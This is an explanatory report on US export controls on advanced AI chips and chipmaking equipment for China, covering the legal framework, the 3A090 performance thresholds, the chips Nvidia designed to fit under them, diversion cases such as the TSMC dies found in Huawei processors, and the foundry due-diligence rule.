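# Export controls on advanced semiconductor technology and the countermeasures of targeted states

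## How advanced chips are made and how governments control their export

Export controls on advanced semiconductors require a government's permission before certain chips, or the machines, software and knowledge used to make them, can go to particular countries or companies or be put to particular uses. The United States has controlled civilian technology with military uses for decades. Since October 2022 it has used a growing set of these rules to limit China's supply of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the Netherlands and Japan have adopted some matching restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Chinese regulators have responded by steering domestic buyers away from some of the chips that the United States still allows, and China has restricted exports of metals and magnets that foreign manufacturers need.

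All of this depends on how few companies can make an advanced chip, which is easiest to see by following a chip from design to use.

### From design file to data centre

The H200 is an AI processor from the American company Nvidia, and in 2026 it was the main product that US officials licensed for export to China. Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the chip's circuit of about 80 billion transistors. Nearly all leading designers buy this software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are both American, and Siemens EDA, which is based in the US but German-owned. AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, works in much the same way. Huawei, the telecoms company behind the Ascend line, is the best-known designer of AI processors in China.

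The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan makes the H200 and almost all of the most advanced AI processors. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States run comparable processes, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, is behind all three. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. One machine lays down a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third etches away the unwanted material, and the cycle repeats many times. The printing step, lithography, has the fewest suppliers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial source of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment, and Japanese firms lead in several materials, including the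 light-sensitive coatings.

Without fast memory, a processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The H200 therefore carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads the Chinese effort to catch up, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a study by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

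Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one device. TSMC does much of this itself, and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do some of it. Server makers typically mount eight H200s in a machine, and a large data centre holds many thousands. The biggest operators are the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Some of them rent out computing time, so a company can train an AI model on chips that it does not own and that never enter its country.

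This concentration gives export controls their force, because a Chinese foundry that cannot buy an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier. The United States fabricates only a minority of the most advanced AI chips on its own soil, and its leverage comes from the software and machines that foreign factories use. A proposed amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) described this advantage as one that the United States holds together with its allies. Allied cooperation matters because if American firms stop selling a type of etching machine and a Japanese firm continues, China still gets the machine. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that, to close this gap, would tighten American equipment controls and bring Dutch and Japanese ones into line.

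The leverage is also incomplete. According to the Congressional Research Service, China still had access in late 2025 to older generations of chip technology, some equipment, materials, open-source technology, joint research, and training for Chinese staff.

### What an export control is in law

The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which replaced most of an expired 1979 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*. ECRA gives the President power to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military (or similar) uses. The President acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS also chairs an interagency process that includes the departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research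 Service, 2021). ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish draft rules for comment, so companies may have no time to prepare. For instance, the new terms in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day they were published.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on a few facts, which appear in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* as plain questions. What is it? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? (A fifth question concerns conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

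Whether an export needs a licence depends on both the item and its destination. BIS assigns each entry on its Commerce Control List an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN); advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. For most entries, the exporter looks up the reason for control, finds the destination on a chart of countries, and needs a licence if there is an X in the matching cell. For AI chips, the regulations name the destinations directly. These include Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

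An item that is not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive it or what it will be used for. An ordinary part, for example, needs one if the seller knows that a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced chips. The weak point of this rule is that it depends on what the seller knows. The Congressional Research Service observes that this limits a company's liability for what happens to its exports.

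The main instrument for controlling recipients is the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign organisations that are, or might become, involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them specified items. Huawei and SMIC are on the list. Because it names organisations one by one, a supplier or partner of a listed company may still be free to buy.

A licence requirement makes a sale subject to government approval rather than banning it. Under the stated policy, officials review some applications case by case, on their facts, and others under a presumption of denial, which means they start from the position that the licence should be refused. Some lawyers regard this presumption as a ban in practice, although BIS said in 2023 that such applications could still win approval. Licence exceptions are standing permissions for sales that meet set conditions.

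Three legal terms mark out which movements count, and Congress defined all of them in ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*:

- An export sends an item out of the United States, or releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.
- A re-export sends the item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer changes the item's end use or end user within one foreign country.

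An American firm that ships a server to Malaysia is exporting it. If the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, and if the buyer sells it to someone else in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Any of the three may need an American licence, even though the re-export and the in-country transfer may involve no Americans.

The rules can also cover goods made outside the United States, as they must to control AI chips from Taiwan. Under the EAR provisions that BIS publishes, a foreign-made product is generally covered when controlled American parts exceed 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. For some sensitive products, any amount is enough. The foreign direct product rule covers specified goods even if they contain no American parts. It applies when the goods are made using American technology or software, or in a plant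 whose essential equipment was made using them. In 2020 BIS used this rule to control chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei.

### Security purpose or commercial advantage

American officials say the controls serve a military purpose. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the most recent major rule, expresses concern that large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

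Critics, including Chinese officials, think the controls protect an American commercial lead, and they can find support in American documents. Congress wrote into ECRA that national security requires the country to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. The Congressional Research Service describes the aims of the chip controls since 2018 as sustaining the US lead and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, "including in defense and intelligence". Defenders use similar language. In the testimony *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025), a former official who helped develop the policy, called the controls one of the most powerful American tools "in the technological competition with China".

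Yet the controls are poorly suited to helping American business. The Congressional Research Service cites trade figures showing that US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, excluding sales through third countries. Nvidia has protested for years about losing Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule also exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. These systems are among the most profitable uses of AI, so a policy aimed simply at holding back Chinese competitors would probably have covered them.

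The decision to allow sales of the H200 to China strengthened the commercial reading of the controls. The January 2026 rule contains security conditions, including checks on who uses the chips. But BIS also required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and capped those sales at half the volume shipped to US customers. The government also takes 25 per cent of the proceeds through a tariff, which it collects when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). This payment does not appear to make the chips any less useful to a military. Supporters of such sales argue that Chinese firms which depend on American chips are less likely to build their own. That argument is at least partly about security, but it favours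 increasing sales, which the original controls were meant to restrict.

Commercial and security concerns probably cannot be cleanly separated. The same data centre can serve a shopping site or an intelligence agency, and many American officials regard the lead in AI as a security asset in its own right.

### The main steps since 2022

- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
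- October 2023: BIS catches chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just below the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and more equipment, and extends its reach over foreign-made goods.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and new duties for foundries and packaging firms.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
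- November 2026: BIS restricts remote use of chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for almost two years without anyone enforcing it. Earlier rules had required licences for AI chips going to China and a limited set of other countries. This rule extended the requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it by tier. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt. Most other countries could obtain chips through approved data centres, within limits on total computing power for each company and country. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep them private.

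The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries, and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied states. Chip companies and several partner governments objected. Under the new Trump administration, BIS came to agree with them, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

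That did not repeal the rule. In one version of the press release the department announced a rescission, and in another it initiated one. In January 2026 Commerce confirmed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued in May, concluded that the promise not to enforce was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. By then BIS had already sent a replacement rule for White House review, on 26 February, and withdrawn it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

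The delay left Chinese companies able to receive advanced chips at sites outside China, and about a year passed before Commerce issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on such sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that, according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. (The new rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, as an executive order requires.) It removes the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It also restores the older groups of restricted countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to forbidden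 buyers or uses. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

### The Chinese agencies

China spreads the work across several bodies. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), the nearest counterpart to BIS, runs China's export controls and handles trade retaliation, such as the anti-dumping case it opened against American analog chips in September 2025. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) directs policy for the electronics and telecoms industries. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, guides investment and approves large projects, so it can influence what equipment goes into new data centres.

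The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and data security. In July 2025, it raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, the same month the US government cleared the chip for sale. The General Administration of Customs inspects goods at the border and can hold up a shipment even if it has all the required US approvals. A sixth agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, enforces competition law. It has had influence over Nvidia since 2020, when it approved the company's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers.

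## How the rules decide which chips need a licence

To find out whether an AI chip needs a licence for China, an exporter first compares the chip's computing power, and its computing power per unit of silicon area, with the fixed thresholds in ECCN 3A090. Since January 2026, the speed of the chip's memory has also affected how officials review licence applications. Separate rules determine whether American law applies when a factory in Taiwan makes the chip or when a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buys it.

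### The two scores

AI models rely mostly on one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The regulations use the term MacTOPS for how many trillions of these operations a chip can perform each second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of 3A090 and defines the scores as follows:

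- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips often run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. For instance, Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the speed for "dense" calculations, not the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data with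 many zeros, which a chip can skip.

The applicable die area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised designs that most foundries adopted at around the 16-nanometre generation. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap die with older, planar transistors.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
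- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A less powerful chip falls under 3A090.b if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

A company selling a 3A090.b data-centre chip to China can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which it tells BIS about the sale and waits 25 days for an answer. The exception doesn't cover data-centre chips in 3A090.a, which need a licence.

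The manufacturers' published speeds give these results for some well-known chips:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Neither |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | about 5,000 | 2,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
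| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

The H100 and H200 score more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the MI325X more than four times, so their die areas make no difference. The H100 would also exceed the density threshold, since its 814-square-millimetre die gives it a density of about 19. The H20 falls below every threshold by design.

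### Why BIS replaced the 2022 test

The original test, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it had a computing score of at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Including the links made some sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a designer could escape the control by slowing down only the links.

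Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the links to 400, kept the computing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

A year later, BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of more chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new test dropped link speed, so the A800's TPP was enough to put it in 3A090.a. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the link-speed criterion, but the new text of 3A090 doesn't contain one. BIS also gave a more detailed TPP formula, because companies had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation".

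Chipmakers could also have evaded a test based on TPP alone by splitting a design into smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each quarter as a separate chip with a TPP of about 3,960. Each would fall below 4,800, but a buyer could combine four to get the computing power of an H100. BIS added performance density to prevent this. Each quarter has a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density is still about 19 and it still falls under 3A090.a.

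To get such a chip out of both categories, the designer would have to spread the same TPP over almost 2,500 square millimetres, roughly three times the area of the largest die that a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure. Density no longer matters below a TPP of 1,600, but using chips that weak is an expensive workaround, because a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H100 and would have to pay to connect them.

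### Chips designed to fit under the lines

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips for China, each just below a different threshold. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. The L20's TPP of about 1,910 is high enough for the density limit of 3.2 to apply, and its density is 3.14. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 threshold. To keep the H20 under the density limit as well, Nvidia used a full-size H100 die with most of the computing capacity missing. At the same TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2.

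The performance limit is higher for cards made for personal computers and workstations. 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. BIS included this exemption so that the fixed thresholds would not catch more and more ordinary graphics chips as those chips improved. Some still exceed the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers.

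The RTX Pro 5500 appears to rely on the same exemption. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, describes it as an export-compliant workstation card and cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them by October 2026, worth more than $35 billion at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million.

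Nvidia will probably fill only a small part of this. One of Reuters' sources said partners might receive 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), from November, gives a lower figure of about 1 per cent, or tens of thousands of cards, but only for deliveries up to early 2027. Nvidia also needs TSMC's capacity for Rubin, its next data-centre platform. Manufacturing therefore limits these sales more than American law does.

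The orders also reveal a weakness in the exemption. It depends on how the seller designs and markets a card, but a buyer with a million workstation cards can put them in a data centre. According to Stan, the three companies want the cards mainly for inference (running trained models to answer users' requests), which is routine work for AI data centres. Chinese companies showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025, when they still hoped that the US government would allow a better one.

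### Memory bandwidth and the January 2026 ceiling

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but the speed of inference often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second. The H20 can do so about 57 times. Although the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, it could therefore write a single answer slightly faster.

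The H20 compares less well in a real data centre, where operators serve many users at once. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters, it uses them for all of those users, so computing power matters more. Long conversations have the opposite effect, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's text. The H20 is far behind in training, which depends mainly on computing power.

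Memory bandwidth came into the rules gradually. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM sold as a separate item, but not HBM already mounted beside a processor. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The public learned of this from Nvidia's securities filing. The thresholds in 3A090 had not changed, so the H20 needed a licence because of the private notice to Nvidia, even though no published threshold required one.

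The January 2026 rule added a memory bandwidth threshold to the published licensing policy. Officials review an application for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and HBM is a fast type of it. The total includes memory inside the chip's package and elsewhere on the board. To stop designers from disguising memory traffic as link traffic, BIS also requires the total to include any DRAM connection that the exporter does not report as part of the chip's links. The exporter must report the speed of the links too, but the bandwidth ceiling does not apply to it.

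The H200 is at about three quarters of both limits. The MI325X is also within them, with a bandwidth of 6,000 and a TPP less than half a per cent below the limit. BIS names both chips as examples, and it probably chose a TPP limit of 21,000 to let the MI325X through. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, and applications to sell it in China still face a presumption of denial.

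Chips under the ceiling still fall under 3A090.a and need a licence, and each application must meet further conditions on supply, security and testing. The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would face a presumption of denial.

### Chips made or bought outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule lets an American agency regulate a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai. The H200 meets the rule's first condition because Nvidia's engineers design it with American software and TSMC makes it with American equipment. The second condition is the chip's destination. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips initially covered China and Macau. BIS extended it in 2023 to most countries in three groups that raise security or arms-control concerns, and since January 2025 it has covered the whole world. A chip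 that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, and the exporter then checks it against 3A090 like any other.

A stricter version applies to organisations on the Entity List that BIS marks with "footnote 4", of which there were 28 at the time of the 2023 rule. Foreign companies need a licence to send them covered goods, or to use such goods in developing or producing any part that one of these organisations makes or orders. BIS confirmed to a commenter that the requirement applies even when an outside company buys a component from a listed organisation, combines it with a foreign-made item, and sells the result to someone else.

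Lawyers call the 25 per cent threshold for American parts the *de minimis* rule. Suppose a Korean company builds a $100,000 machine for a Chinese customer. If $30,000 of its parts, or 30 per cent, are American and would themselves need a licence for China, the machine is subject to the EAR. With $20,000 of such parts, it would fall below the threshold, although the foreign direct product rule might still apply. Manufacturers can therefore sometimes avoid American jurisdiction by replacing a few components. The November 2026 rule removes this option for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explain that a covered American item there remains controlled even inside a foreign machine, however small its share of the machine's value.

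A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where sales need no licence. BIS found credible reports that companies were doing this, and in November 2023 it introduced a headquarters test. A sale now needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Group D:5, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

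In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for 3A090.a chips out of its own section of the regulations and merged it into a new worldwide licence requirement. When Commerce dropped enforcement of the rule that May, companies were unsure whether the older requirement was suspended too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

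BIS answered on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that the requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the promise not to enforce covered only sales to companies without a parent company from China or another D:5 country. In June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that servers and other products containing 3A090.a chips also needed a licence. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

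Whether there was a gap is still disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) traces the Sunday announcement to an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", that began circulating in Washington two days earlier. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS maintains that the requirement has applied continuously since 2023.

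BIS has the stronger legal case, since nobody had repealed the requirement. But for 3A090.a chips, the requirement remained only in a provision that Commerce had said it would not enforce. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, describes the result as a "snapback" to the 2023 requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing had changed. It seems that the requirement applied throughout, but that companies misunderstood the rules and BIS did not correct them for a year. Companies that sold to Chinese subsidiaries in that time may now face penalties.

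Combined with the January 2026 policy, the headquarters test has the odd effect of making it harder for a Chinese company to get a licence for H200s to use abroad than in China. Officials would consider an application from Alibaba case by case if the chips were for a data centre in Hangzhou, but would presume refusal if they were for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

### Fixed thresholds and the alternatives

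The 4,800 threshold has not changed since 2022, when it was just below the A100's score. The B200 scores 7.5 times the threshold, so the gap between the best American chips and those China can buy without a licence has widened with no further action from BIS. The widening was deliberate. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale" approach of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for as large a lead as possible. BIS endorsed that view in 2023 when a commenter questioned it.

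A fixed number lets a company check a chip years before it goes on sale, and a customs officer needs only a datasheet. But it also gives designers an exact target, and it does not reflect what Chinese companies can make for themselves. In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that its list was meant for items that Chinese companies need and cannot produce at home. Once Huawei can sell a chip well above the threshold, blocking a weaker American one mainly helps Huawei. So far, though, Chinese chips have not matched the H200's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November.

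One alternative is a threshold that rises as chips improve. If BIS had allowed sales of any chip with up to half the TPP of the best one on general sale in the United States, the limit would have been about 7,900 when the H100 was the leader and 18,000 with the B200. American companies would lose fewer sales, and the United States would keep the same relative lead. But each American advance would automatically let China buy more powerful chips, and a chip does not become less useful for designing weapons or breaking into networks because a better one exists elsewhere.

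The January 2026 ceiling applies this idea manually. It is set at 58 per cent of the B200's TPP, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended it in a BIS press release, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the rule contains no formula or timetable for the next change, which gives Nvidia a reason to keep lobbying and Chinese buyers a reason to hold out for better chips, as they did with the RTX 6000D.

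BIS could also limit total computing power instead of the power of each chip. About seven H20s have the same TPP as one H100, and a developer with enough weak chips can still train a strong model, though less efficiently. The November 2026 control on data centres takes this approach, with a threshold of 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s. Limits on total computing power match US concerns more closely, but they are much harder to enforce because officials have to know what is inside a building in another country and who is using it.

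For that reason, BIS will probably keep a per-chip threshold as its first filter, whatever else it adds. The threshold works only if BIS updates it quickly when designers find what it fails to measure. BIS took a year to deal with the A800 and more than three years to put a processor's memory bandwidth into a published rule.

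## Controls on chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to a finished chip, but a foundry often ships a bare die, which another company later joins to memory and perhaps to other dies. The foundry may not know what the finished device will be able to do. Since December 2024 BIS has controlled HBM as a separate product. Since January 2025 it has also required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced chip they make for someone else is a controlled AI processor until they can show otherwise.

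### How packaging joins logic and memory

An H200 contains one large logic die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack delivers 800 gigabytes a second, for a total of 4,800, over 1,024 data wires that each carry about 6 gigabits a second. The six stacks together need more than 6,000 data wires, which is too many for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers mount the logic die and the memory on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring.

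The main steps are:

1. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes through each memory die and fills them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias. It then thins the dies and stacks eight or more of them on a base die, which handles communication with the processor.
2. The foundry tests the logic dies, cuts them from the wafer and throws away the faulty ones.
3. The packaging company places a logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on the interposer. Tiny balls of solder, about 40 micrometres apart, connect them to its wiring.
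4. The company fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the interposer until its own vias are exposed, and adds larger solder balls.
5. It mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small and dense circuit board that connects the device to the rest of the server.

Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. In 3D packaging, dies sit on top of each other, and hybrid bonding connects them most closely. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, so that copper pads on one die fuse directly with copper pads on the other, without solder. The pads can be 10 micrometres apart or less. A square millimetre has room for 625 connections at a spacing of 40 micrometres and 10,000 at a spacing of 10, and the shorter connections also use less energy. AMD's MI325X uses both methods, with computing dies bonded on top of communication dies and HBM alongside. A speck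 of dust can hold the two surfaces apart, so hybrid bonding needs much cleaner cutting and polishing than solder does.

Good packaging can partly make up for an older fabrication process. Faster memory helps with inference whatever process the foundry used for the logic die. A designer can also double a package's computing power by putting two dies in it, as Huawei did with the Ascend 910C. A company that struggles to make large dies without defects can make several small ones and join them.

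Packaging does not improve the transistors themselves. TSMC says its 5-nanometre process uses about 30 per cent less power than its 7-nanometre process at the same speed, and fits about 1.8 times as much logic into the same area. A company that uses two older dies instead of one newer die therefore pays for more silicon, electricity and cooling. Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's EUV machines, says in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026) that packaging can raise a chip's overall performance but cannot fully replace the advantages of EUV. Zeiss has a commercial interest in the question, but the power figures support its view.

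### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The foreign direct product rule cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Outside researchers have estimated that TSMC made between 2 million and 3 million of these dies.

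Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so a routine check of the customer's name would have found no match. TSMC also supplied only the dies, which another party then packaged with HBM to make the finished processor.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced AI chips. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List, in a rule that added 14 organisations in China and two in Singapore. In April 2025 Reuters reported that a US investigation could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC.

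In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of an order if the device would have more than 50 billion transistors and contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this guidance was inadequate, because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and then hire a packaging company to build it into something more powerful. Foundries couldn't always check a chip's performance, because some contracts barred them from analysing the customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway.

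BIS wrote in the new rule that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical", though it did not name Sophgo. To address this risk, the rule relies on facts that a foundry can check itself, such as the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The January 2025 rule applies to logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. Many processors for phones, televisions and cars meet this description. A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the change as an expansion of 3A090.a, although the TPP and density thresholds stayed the same. The presumption binds only foundries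 and OSATs, so a phone company that later resells the chip can classify it in the normal way.

A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption with any one of three kinds of evidence:

- **From the designer:** a designer that BIS has approved or authorised provides a datasheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds.
- **From the foundry:** the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package has fewer transistors than the limit.
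- **From the packaging company:** an OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. BIS presumably scheduled the increases because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation, and excluded packages with HBM from them because few products other than AI processors need such fast memory.

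To avoid arguments about how to count, BIS provided a formula:

- Approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimetre that the process can fit × die area in square millimetres

The foundry adds up the results for the dies in the package. The formula tends to overestimate, because real designs are less dense than the process allows. A company with a borderline chip can instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

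Suppose that in 2025 a Chinese company designed a 100-square-millimetre television processor, and TSMC made it with a 7-nanometre process that fits about 91 million transistors into each square millimetre. The chip would have about 9 billion transistors. If TSMC or ASE packaged it in Taiwan, that company's attestation would clear it. If the designer sent the dies to a packaging company in China, the presumption would stand however small the chip was, because no company headquartered there can join the approved list.

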